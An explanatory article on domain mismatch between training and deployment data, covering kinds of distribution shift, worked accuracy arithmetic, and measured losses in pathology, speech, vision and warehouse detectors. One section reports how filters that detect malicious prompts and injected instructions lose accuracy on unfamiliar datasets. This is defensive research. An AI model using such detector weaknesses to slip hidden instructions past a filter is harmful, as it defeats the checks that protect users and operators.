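# Domain mismatch between training and deployment, and whether human model selection can mitigate it

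## What is domain mismatch, and when does it make a model vulnerable?

Domain mismatch is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use, where that difference can affect how well the model works. A program trained to read scans from one hospital's machines may do worse on another hospital's scans, and a car's vision system may do worse when the weather changes or the manufacturer moves the camera. Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of training, but those examples normally come from the same collection as the training data, so the test score can stay high while accuracy in the new setting falls.

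Developers can respond to domain mismatch by gathering new data or changing how they train the model. A cheaper option is to train several models and have someone who knows the deployment setting choose one. How much this could help depends on what goes wrong under mismatch and how much of that the person can know.

### Domains, distributions and regions

Researchers use the word "domain" loosely. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, found three definitions: a set of possible inputs with the probability of each; a distribution over inputs plus a rule that assigns their labels; and a labelled sample from a joint distribution of inputs and labels. Under the first definition, two hospitals that see the same scans but disagree about what counts as a tumour share a domain, even though their disagreement matters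 when moving a model between them. Defining a domain as a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each input together with each label, separates the two hospitals. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, a commentary for researchers in information systems, uses this definition.

A domain is a setting, such as one hospital, one camera or one group of users, that produces inputs and correct answers with its own frequencies. The training data come from the source distribution, and the model's inputs in deployment come from the target distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) defines both as joint distributions over inputs and labels. It allows the same input to have different labels, which leaves room for labelling errors and for causes that the input does not record.

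A region is a smaller, recognisable part of the input space, such as night-time images or messages in one dialect. One domain usually contains many regions, and the same region can appear in many domains.

### How source and target can differ

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

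and researchers name most kinds of mismatch after the factor that moves.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while the correct output for any given input stays the same. The standard example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. It should still label pedestrians as pedestrians, but most of its inputs are now dark and low-contrast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists other causes, including a sensor that has begun to blur, a software module that uses Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

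Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of a prevention campaign that cuts the rate of an infection. Fewer patients at a clinic then have it, but those who do have the same symptoms as before. A model that learned the old rate will diagnose the infection too often. Label shift arises naturally where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

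Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and label, so that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, customers who receive deep discounts by email might once have been likely to leave a shop but now be likely to stay. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, applies the same three categories to these models and lists the merging of two classes into one as a form of concept shift.

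Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of different groups in the data, while the data within each group stays the same. For example, a speech recogniser trained mostly on speakers of one dialect might be sold in a city where half the customers speak another. This overlaps with covariate shift, since changing the mix of groups also changes the mix of inputs. The separate name is useful because it draws attention to the groups, and accuracy often varies a good deal between them.

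Real cases tend to combine these kinds of shift. The discount example comes from a large American online retailer described in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*. In September 2013 the company built a model to predict which new customers would not buy again within a year. Because each outcome took a year to observe, the training data stopped at customers who first bought in September 2012. In October 2012 the company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion, after years in which no offer exceeded 20% off. The customers the model had to score from October 2013 on differed from those in the training data (covariate shift), and the link between discount emails and leaving had reversed (concept shift). The probability that a neural network would rank a random customer who left above a random customer who stayed fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The company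 could not measure this drop at the time because the true outcomes arrived only months later.

### What a test score averages away

Subpopulation shift allows exact arithmetic. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for shifts that occur in practice, treats the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same components with different weights. Let the components be regions, let $w_r^T$ be the share of target inputs that come from region $r$, and let $a_r$ be the model's accuracy there. Drawing a random target input amounts to picking a region with probability $w_r^T$ and then an input from within it. The probability that the model gets that input right is therefore

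$$\text{accuracy on the target} = \sum_r w_r^T\, a_r .$$

The ordinary test score is the same sum with the source weights $w_r^S$ in place of the target weights.

Take a model that is 95% accurate in region A and 60% accurate in region B. If 95% of the source data come from A, the test score is

$$0.95 \times 95\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 93.25\% .$$

If A and B are equally common in deployment, the same model scores $0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 60\% = 77.5\%$. If every input comes from B, it scores 60%. Each percentage point of traffic that moves from A to B lowers accuracy by 0.35 points, because the model is 35 points less accurate on B. A model that was 93.25% accurate in both regions would have had the same test score, and its accuracy would not have dropped when the mix changed.

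A developer could read through all the test errors and still miss the problem. Out of 10,000 test inputs, this model gets 475 wrong in region A, where it is strong, and 200 wrong in region B, where it is weak. More than twice as many failures come from the strong region, so nothing would look odd unless the developer thought to sort them by region.

The formula assumes that $a_r$ is the same in both settings. This holds if the inputs within each region are similar in source and target and the labelling rule is the same. Concept shift breaks this assumption because it changes the regional accuracies, so source scores are a poor guide even if they cover every region. If the target contains a region that the source lacks, the source provides no $a_r$ for the sum.

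*When not to use machine learning* (Carbone, 2022) traces the problem to expecting one test set to be both unseen by the model and representative of the conditions of use. A random slice of the training database is unseen but may not be representative. Carbone suggests shuffling source and deployment data together and checking whether a person can tell them apart. This is quick and would catch the night-time camera, but it would miss a concept shift in which the inputs look the same and only the right answers have changed, and it could easily miss a modest change in proportions. If the two sets do differ, Carbone asks for enough labelled examples from the deployment setting to confirm that the model works there, and holds that a model nobody can check in this way should not be used.

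### When a weak region is a vulnerability

Calling a drop in accuracy a vulnerability is a stronger claim than calling it a nuisance, and it can be checked against the definitions security agencies use. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Some mention only exploitation, but several cover any weakness that someone may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The entry for *threat source* likewise includes situations as well as attackers, so under these broader definitions a weakness can be a vulnerability even without an attacker.

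On that reading, the model in the example is vulnerable, and the three accuracy figures correspond to three ways it can receive inputs from the weak region, B. The first is by chance. Even in the source setting, where accuracy is 93.25%, one input in twenty comes from B, and the model gets 40% of those wrong. If B is a group of patients, they face that error rate however high the average is. The second is through drift, a gradual or sudden change in proportions that lowers accuracy to 77.5%, even though no one intends it and no single input looks strange. The third is through an opponent who has discovered B and sends inputs only from there, so the model's accuracy on that person's inputs is 60%.

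*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, also covers "natural vulnerabilities", which arise in models that nobody has tampered with. In one example, a classifier sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools in the training data often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model comes to treat the field as a sign of a school. It will then mistake a base for a school if the base happens to have a field or, worse, if an opponent who knows about the association builds one there. The opponent doesn't need to alter the photograph. Reese and colleagues reserve the term "natural vulnerabilities" for associations strong enough to exploit systematically. That seems right, because every classifier makes some mistakes, and an isolated one is of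 little use to an opponent who cannot reproduce it.

They also tried to measure such weaknesses. For a fixed true class, they compared the model's error rate $p$ on the $n$ images with some attribute against its error rate $p'$ on the $n'$ images without it, and scaled the difference by its sampling error:

$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\tfrac{1}{n}+\tfrac{1}{n'}\right)}},$$

where $p^*$ is the error rate over both sets together. Their model was an image classifier that they adapted to a public collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories, on which it reached 67% accuracy. For military facilities, images taken between eight and nine in the morning differed from the rest of the day with a score of 14.3 in absolute value, where about 2 already counts as statistically significant. Some caution is in order. The score grows with the number of images, so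 a large value shows that a difference is real without showing that it is big. The method also assumes that attributes such as hour and location are independent of each other and of the class, which Reese and colleagues concede is a strong assumption. They call the analysis exploratory. Still, it shows that anyone with metadata and labels can search for weak regions, and that includes an opponent.

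Who is to blame for a failure depends partly on whether it occurs within the system's operational design domain, the conditions under which safety engineers specify that it should work. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside that domain, but a rare European sign lies within it. If the model never properly learned the rare sign, because it had too few examples or because of how training went, it may fail under conditions its designers said it could handle. A good overall test score gives them no reason to look for this weakness.

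### The contrast with adversarial examples

The best-known way to fool a model on purpose is the adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines this as a modified testing sample that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Typically the attacker starts from an input that the model handles correctly and searches for a change, sometimes too small for a person to notice, that changes the model's answer. Arbitrary changes can fail. When Reese and colleagues tried to fool traffic-sign classifiers with patches in the background of the image, plain black patches and patches of random noise had no effect at any size. Patches that showed an unfamiliar traffic sign had more varied results, but still did significantly worse than patches optimised against the model.

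Inputs from a weak region need no such search or alteration, because someone only has to pick them. However, the line between these inputs and adversarial examples is less sharp than this suggests. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define an adversarial example more broadly, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which would include the soccer field. They also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify an ordinary input. Many defences against small alterations raise the error rate on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that this makes the test set attack easier.

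Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the paper, disagrees with part of this in one of its sections, arguing that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one and repeat it. In a talk, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he notes that an attacker can search for a single input that causes a mistake and send it every time. The model in the worked example is 60% accurate against an opponent who sends random inputs from B. But an opponent who can see the results and try again will soon find an input the model gets wrong, and can reduce its accuracy to zero by sending only that input.

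An organisation can also miss weak regions because the guidance it follows doesn't cover them. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy, from their guide, so an organisation that follows it closely could defend against altered images and never check how well its model works at night.

### Choosing a model by hand

One proposed remedy is human selection, in which a person who knows the deployment setting chooses a model from a candidate pool of trained models. A person may be needed because source data often cannot settle the choice. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) imagine pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both score perfectly on these pictures, a problem called underspecification. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert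 is enough to distinguish them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the missing information could come from a few target labels or from a person's judgement of which parts of the picture each model relies on.

A second model that is 93% accurate in region A and 88% in region B scores 92.75% on the source data, half a point below the earlier model, so an automatic rule that picks the higher test score rejects it. But the second model is more accurate overall when more than one input in fifteen comes from B, and with equal shares it scores 90.5% against 77.5%. If an opponent can choose the inputs, the proportions hardly matter, and the sensible comparison is worst-group accuracy, the score in each model's weakest region, which is 88% for the second model and 60% for the earlier one. A person choosing between the models therefore needs to know what the target data contain, which the training data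 do not record, and how each model performs on them. A ward nurse, for example, may know that half the patients are children but not which of two models fails on children.

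## How much accuracy do models lose when the domain changes?

Measured accuracy losses from 2025 and 2026 range from about one percentage point to more than fifty. Models that score almost the same on familiar data can differ by nearly that whole range in how much accuracy they lose. The model with 95% accuracy in one region and 60% in another was an invented example.

### A filter for malicious prompts

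Companies that build products on language models often place a filter in front of the model to catch malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email the model will read. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) built such filters and measured how well they work on prompts from an unfamiliar source. The main filter uses the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which are the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. A logistic regression classifies the prompt as harmless or malicious by turning a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

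Fomin measured the filter's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and chance is 0.5. On held-out prompts from datasets it had trained on, the filter scored 0.997. Fomin then used 18 public datasets, with 105,000 prompts in all, training on 17 and testing on the one left out, until each had been left out once. Across all the left-out prompts, the AUC was 0.912. This means the filter rated the harmless prompt as more dangerous in 88 of every 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, up from 3.

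The gap arises partly because several of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a filter that can identify a prompt's source dataset can infer its label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

The loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset, from 94.5% to 69.1% on another, and from 99.2% to 82.6% on a third, which consisted entirely of harmless office emails from the company Enron. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples of the dataset. A firm that installed this filter without training it on similar mail might therefore see it flag about one in six ordinary emails.

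A change of domain makes it harder for a security team to choose a threshold. At an AUC of 0.997, the team can catch nearly every attack with hardly any false alarms. On unfamiliar datasets, the filter at its default threshold flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts and caught 66.7% of the instructions hidden in documents. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to 3.7% but also cut detections to 53.1%. On a service that handles 100,000 harmless prompts a day, even the lower rate would mean 3,700 false alarms daily.

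The headline figure pools scores from many separately trained classifiers, whose scales may differ. Some of the drop may come from scores shifting up or down for a whole dataset while their ranking within it stayed accurate. A deployed filter uses a single threshold, so these shifts would hurt it too.

Fomin repeated the test with activations from three other language models. The resulting filters all scored above 0.99 on familiar datasets and between 0.829 and 0.920 on unfamiliar ones. The filters also had different weaknesses. On one dataset of attacks against AI agents, the Llama filter caught 98.9% of the attacks, while a filter built on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

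### Hospitals, laboratories and scanners

In pathology, the task can stay the same while only the laboratory changes. Hospitals slice, stain and scan tissue, and each step affects the colour and texture of the image. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024, revised 2026) graded prostate cancer in about 10,000 biopsies from two hospitals, Radboud in the Netherlands and Karolinska in Sweden. They built their graders on pathology foundation models, which are large image models that other groups had pretrained on up to three million slides. They measured agreement with the recorded grades using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises larger grading errors more heavily. With UNI, a widely used foundation model, kappa was 0.888 when the grader was trained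 and tested on a mixture of both hospitals, and 0.247 when it was trained on Radboud alone and tested on Karolinska.

The two hospitals also have different proportions of each grade, so Gustafsson and Rantalainen repeated the test with equal numbers of every grade, and the drop shrank only slightly. Changing the mix of grades within Radboud had little effect, which suggests that differences in image appearance are the main cause. Adding more Radboud slides improved results at Radboud but not at Karolinska. The experiment can't separate the effects of staining, scanners and patients, and if pathologists at the two hospitals grade differently, some of the loss is concept shift, which image processing would not remove.

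A simpler task shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell from a slide's thumbnail whether the laboratory had preserved the tissue in formalin or frozen it. The model was 89% accurate on slides from the same Munich laboratory and 81% accurate on a large public collection scanned with a different machine from the same maker. On slides from two other makers' scanners, its accuracy was 56% and 50%. In the 50% case, the slides were half of each type, so the model did no better than chance, and its other scores imply that it put nearly every slide in the same class. Yet its AUC there was 0.72, well above chance. The model could still partly rank the slides, but its threshold was wrong for the new scanner.

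A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large rise in one kind of error. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* describes a skin-cancer detector that was 96.5% accurate in its original setting, 90.0% at a hospital in Helsinki and 92.4% at Radboud. The share of tumour slides it missed rose from 0.9% to 12.2% in Helsinki and 19.3% at Radboud. Overall accuracy stayed high at Radboud because most slides there had no tumour, and the detector was very good at recognising those. The Helsinki figures are rough because the sample had only 80 slides.

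### Pictures with a misleading cue

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They began with about 56,000 questions from existing benchmarks, took the 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong, and kept those where human reviewers agreed that a misleading cue was to blame. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella on a sunny day. The researchers then generated images with and without the cue, and kept the 124 questions on which the accuracy of at least one of three models fell by at least 30 points when the cue was present.

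None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on these questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored between 64% and 85%. The gap is partly due to how the questions were chosen, because a set built from one model's mistakes will be hard for that model and probably for similar ones. OpenAI's o3 was not used to select the questions, so it gives a somewhat fairer comparison. It scored 50.0% on the generated images with the cue and 85.5% on ordinary questions. Newer systems have since replaced all 15 models, so these scores should not be read as the accuracy of current models.

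Yang and colleagues measured accuracy in a weak region but not the share of real use that falls there, which is the region's weight in the previous section's sum. Their attempted remedy raised accuracy in that region but lowered it elsewhere. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on generated images with misleading cues raised its score on unseen kinds of cue from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its overall performance fell by about 14 points.

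### Distant microphones and other accents

Speech researchers measure word error rate, the number of words a system substitutes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated how the recordings would sound in various rooms. Because the speakers and sentences stayed the same, the change in error rate comes almost entirely from the acoustics. Averaged over 15 leading systems, the error rate was 4.4% close to the microphone, 10.1% at a distance with little background noise, and 41.3% at a distance with a lot of it. The gap between systems also widened, from a range of 3.8% to 5.4% close to the microphone to a range of 28.4% to 57.0% at a distance with a lot of noise.

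Not all of that error comes from mismatch, because heavy noise destroys some of the speech, and even a system trained entirely on speech from noisy rooms would struggle. Saini and colleagues report no results for human listeners, so the benchmark can't show how much of the error a better-prepared system could avoid.

Speech recognition accuracy depends on the speaker's accent, even though an accent removes nothing from the audio signal. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) collected 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents and tested 12 openly available systems on them. OpenAI's Whisper large v3 had an error rate of 8.1% on Australian speakers and 20.1% on Chinese speakers. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B ranged from 4.7% on Australian speakers to 11.1% on Scottish ones. A call centre that tested either system only on the accent it recognises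 best would see more than double that error rate on the accent it recognises worst.

### Does broader pretraining narrow the gap?

A model trained on slides from many laboratories should encounter fewer unfamiliar slides in use, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained seven classifiers on slides from one British hospital to distinguish 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. They tested them on that hospital's slides and on 813 others from a collection stained at 74 institutions. Six of the classifiers used pathology foundation models. The seventh used ResNet50, a standard image network with no pretraining on pathology images from elsewhere.

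| Model | Accuracy at the home hospital | Accuracy on the 74-institution slides | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

Averaged over the 14 diagnoses, every foundation model lost at most half as much as ResNet50, and the best lost about a sixth as much. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate-cancer models, cites an analysis of 20 pathology foundation models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust to differences between hospitals (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust. Newer architectures can help even without broad pretraining. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*,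 neural networks reached an AUC of about 0.96 at one outside site when identifying current kidney injury, while two simpler methods reached 0.69 and 0.63. All of the models did much worse when predicting injury 72 hours ahead.

The sarcoma results are harder to reconcile with those of Gustafsson and Rantalainen, whose graders lost most of their agreement despite using some of the same families of foundation model. The scanner probably explains part of the difference. Chai and colleagues used the same make of scanner for the home slides and the slides from 74 institutions, so mainly the staining changed. Radboud and Karolinska used different makes of scanner and different laboratory procedures. When Chai and colleagues changed the scanner in a separate experiment, several of the foundation models did noticeably worse.

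Gustafsson and Rantalainen also compared older foundation models with successors trained on at least twice as many slides. Three such successors improved only a little across hospitals, and not in every test. One possible reason is that training on more slides strengthens the information a model captures about both the hospital and the tissue. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) could identify a tissue sample's hospital from the output of each of 20 models, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each hospital) of 91% to 100%. The outputs also separated tumour from normal tissue very well. Models that grouped samples more by tissue type than by hospital lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were correlated in later training data.

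Pretraining on captions as well as images may help, but the evidence conflicts. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which one hospital supplied a growing share of one diagnosis, then tested on balanced data. The two models pretrained with captions averaged 85.0% and 76.5% accuracy over all levels of imbalance, compared with 67% to 72% for the four pretrained on images alone. But one of the two, CONCH, was among the weakest models in Gustafsson and Rantalainen's test across hospitals.

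Outside medicine, too, larger models are not consistently more accurate. Fomin's partial run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 gave an AUC of 0.910 on unfamiliar datasets, no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's 0.912. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored five points higher than the 11-billion-parameter version on ordinary questions, but more than four points lower on generated images with a misleading cue. Whisper v3 cut its predecessor's error rate on Indian accents from 33.0% to 11.9%, but was worse on seven of the other 13 accents. Qwen3-ASR was better than Whisper v3 on every accent, and the gap between its best and worst accents was about half as wide in percentage points, though its error rate on the worst accent was still more than twice that on the best. Some of Whisper's disadvantage came from the automatic tool that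 split the calls into segments.

Broader pretraining therefore tends to reduce losses without making them predictable, and a little data from the target setting can help much more. When Chai and colleagues added 121 outside slides to the 835 from the home hospital, the three foundation models with the largest losses improved significantly, as did ResNet50. Gustafsson and Rantalainen replaced a small fraction of their Radboud training slides with Karolinska ones and nearly matched the results of training on Karolinska slides alone. They caution that their test slides also came from Karolinska, so the gain may not extend to a third hospital.

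### How the choice of held-out data affects the loss

In nearly all of these cases, a high score on familiar data was a poor guide to how large the loss would be. For example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, trained three detectors at Amazon to spot misaligned forks on the lifts that move goods between floors. In the laboratory, the detectors scored 94.9%, 95.3% and 96.1% on a measure of how well they located the forks' parts. At a real warehouse, their accuracy in deciding whether a fork was faulty was 63.4%, 3.2% and 93.4% respectively. The measures differ, so subtracting one from the other would not give the accuracy lost. Picking the detector with the top laboratory score would have found the best one, but that score was only 0.8 points higher than the score of a detector that was almost always wrong on site.

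Even the good result needs careful interpretation, because a detector that never reported a fault would have scored 100% accuracy at the warehouse. For each detector, the accuracy and the false-alarm rate there add up to 100%, which implies that every test image showed a sound fork.

The loss also depends on how far the test data are from the training data. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on several variants of it. The leading model, DINO, scored 75.1% on the original test images. It scored 61.4%, or 14 points lower, on a second set that researchers had gathered by repeating the original procedure. On drawings and other artistic renditions, which cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes, it scored 18.9%, or 56 points lower than on the original images. The ranking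 also changed, with the model MoCo third on the original images and first on the renditions.

A model is less likely to pass a test by accident when whole datasets are left out, as Fomin did, than when the data are split at random, but the result still depends on how well the test data represent deployment. Fomin notes that this method will understate the loss in deployment when the datasets were collected in similar ways, and that unrepresentative datasets can bias the estimate in either direction. Simulation raises the same issue. Saini and colleagues compared their simulated rooms with recordings from a real office and found similar average error rates, 27.7% and 29.0%.

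Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, simulated five hospitals by recolouring images from one public collection. Their method for detecting oral cancer reached an AUC of 90.6% on simulated hospitals left out of training. On images from 150 real patients from other institutions, their method and all nine alternatives performed at chance. The simulated hospitals differed only in colour, while the new images also differed in magnification, and so in how much tissue each one showed.

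## Why do models overfit particular regions of their training data?

In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Most of the filters, graders and detectors in the previous section did not do this, because they scored well on new data from familiar sources and were weak only on particular kinds of input. Some of those inputs came from regions that the training data never covered. But a model can also be weak on inputs that were rare in its training data, and even on inputs that it handled correctly earlier in training.

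### Common regions dominate the average

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example. It then adjusts the model to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. Grouping the $n$ training examples by region turns that average into a weighted sum,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i = \sum_r w_r^S\,\bar{\ell}_r ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\bar{\ell}_r$ is the average loss within region $r$, and $w_r^S$ is the region's share of the source data. Take again a source in which 95% of examples come from region A and 5% from region B. Suppose an adjustment lowers the loss by 0.1 on every A example and raises it by 1 on every B example. The average changes by $-0.095 + 0.05 = -0.045$, so training favours the adjustment, although it harms each B example ten times as much as it helps each A example. With these shares,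 training would favour any trade in which the harm per example was less than 19 times the benefit.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki et al., 2024) reports how well ordinary training of this kind performs on four standard benchmarks. Each benchmark divides its data into groups, some of them rare.

| Benchmark | Task | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird, against varying backgrounds | 97.3% | 72.6% |
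| CelebA | Blond or not, in photographs of celebrities | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | 83.1% | 69.5% |

On CelebA, little of the accuracy gap comes from the worst group being harder to classify. A method that trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss reaches 88.3% accuracy on that group and still averages 93.1%. The images therefore contained the information needed to classify that group, but ordinary training used it poorly.

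The greater weight of common examples in the average loss does not fully explain why models overfit particular regions. Regions compete only if the model cannot fit both, and a large network usually can. Once the network fits the common examples well, the rare ones supply most of the remaining loss. For example, if region A has 95% of the data and an average loss of 0.01, and region B has 5% and an average loss of 1, then A contributes 0.0095 to the total and B contributes 0.05. Training should then mostly reduce the loss in B. What the network learns from B depends on which features it already relies on and on whether it can memorise the examples there.

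### When the background is the better clue

Lee, Yao and Finn illustrated underspecification with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The same example shows why a model might rely on the wrong feature. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common in the training set, and that the background matches the animal in 95% of the pictures. Suppose also that the animal's shape gives the right answer in 90% of pictures in any domain, because in the rest the animal is distant, half hidden or badly lit. On the training data, a classifier that uses only the background is 95% accurate and one that uses only the shape is 90% accurate, so minimising average loss favours the background.

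If the two clues go wrong independently, a classifier that uses both does no better than one that uses the background alone. The background is right and the shape wrong in $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of pictures, and the reverse holds in $0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5\%$. When the clues disagree, the background is therefore about twice as likely to be right, so the best possible classifier for this source always follows the background.

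On a farm where cows and camels are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, the background classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the shape classifier still scores 90%. The background classifier is right about every cow on grass and wrong about every cow on sand, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. In general, its accuracy equals the share of pictures in which the background matches the animal, so it beats the shape classifier only when that share is above 90%. Someone who knows the farm could estimate the share, but nothing in the training data indicates that it might change.

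In this example, any learner that minimised average loss would use the background, because it carries more information about the source. Neural networks also tend to learn the features that are easiest to fit, even if a more complicated feature would predict the label better, which researchers call simplicity bias. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives examples from earlier research, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, which helped it predict the label because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding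 to unrelated cues.

Larger models trained on more varied data still take such shortcuts. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this includes foundation models with billions of parameters, and that those used in pathology encode the scanner and the laboratory's preparation of the tissue. This is consistent with the previous section's results for 20 pathology foundation models.

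Shortcuts are sometimes worth keeping. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) argues that models that use shortcuts and models that avoid them each perform better in different regions. Grass is useful evidence when the animal is hard to make out, so a model that ignores it loses accuracy on the common pictures. In the example, the background classifier gets every cow on grass right, while the shape classifier gets only 90% of them right. Developers might therefore want both kinds of model in their candidate pool.

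### Memorising the exceptions

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns the background first, but not why it keeps relying on the background after it has fitted the common pictures and only the exceptions are left to learn from. Those exceptions, such as a cow on sand, should push the network towards using the animal's shape. Bayat and colleagues show that this can happen and what prevents it.

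In a small simulation of the cow and camel problem, each input has a core feature that depends only on the label, like the animal, and a spurious feature, like the background, that matches the label in 90% of the training data and 50% of the test data. The spurious feature is larger in scale, so the network learns it sooner. In one version, the inputs contain only these two features. The network first learns the background, which gets the common examples right, and then shifts to the core feature because that is the only way to reduce the remaining loss. It ends up accurate even on test examples whose background doesn't match the label.

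In the other version, each input also contains its own random detail, like the blades of grass and noise in a real photograph. The network again learns the background first, then uses the random detail to recognise each exception and label it correctly. The training loss falls to zero, so training no longer pushes the network to learn the animal. The memorised details don't help on new pictures, so the network relies on the background.

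Bayat and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features. In the limit of a large training set and very weak regularisation (the penalty that keeps weights small), the classifier gets every training example right, whether or not the examples contain individual detail. If they contain none, it also gets every new example right. If they do, it classifies every new example by its background, provided that each example has enough detail to distinguish it from the others and that the background is a strong enough shortcut for training to learn it faster than the other features. The background need only match the label in more than 50.1% of the training data. In the simulated setting, such a classifier would score 100% on its training data, 90% on new data from the same source and 50% where the background no longer matches.

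Many different solutions fit the training data perfectly, and which one a network finds affects how it treats rare regions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, suggested that large networks tend towards solutions that memorise fewer examples. If the background predicts the label in 95% of 1,000 pictures and the shape predicts it in 90%, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 exceptions and one that relies on the shape has to memorise 100, so this tendency would favour the background.

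If the shape is a perfect clue, it leaves no exceptions, so counting exceptions favors the shape instead. The simulation by Bayat and colleagues suggests that a network can still rely on the background in that case if the background is easier to learn. The two accounts therefore attribute reliance on a shortcut to different properties, how informative it is and how easy it is to learn, and real shortcuts may often have both.

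Sagawa and colleagues tested their account on CelebA, where blond men are the smallest group. They weighted the training loss so that every group counted equally, and trained the same kind of network at many sizes. The smallest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% on the training pictures and 25.6% on new ones. The large networks fitted every training example and had lower average error, but their worst-group error on new pictures was above 60%.

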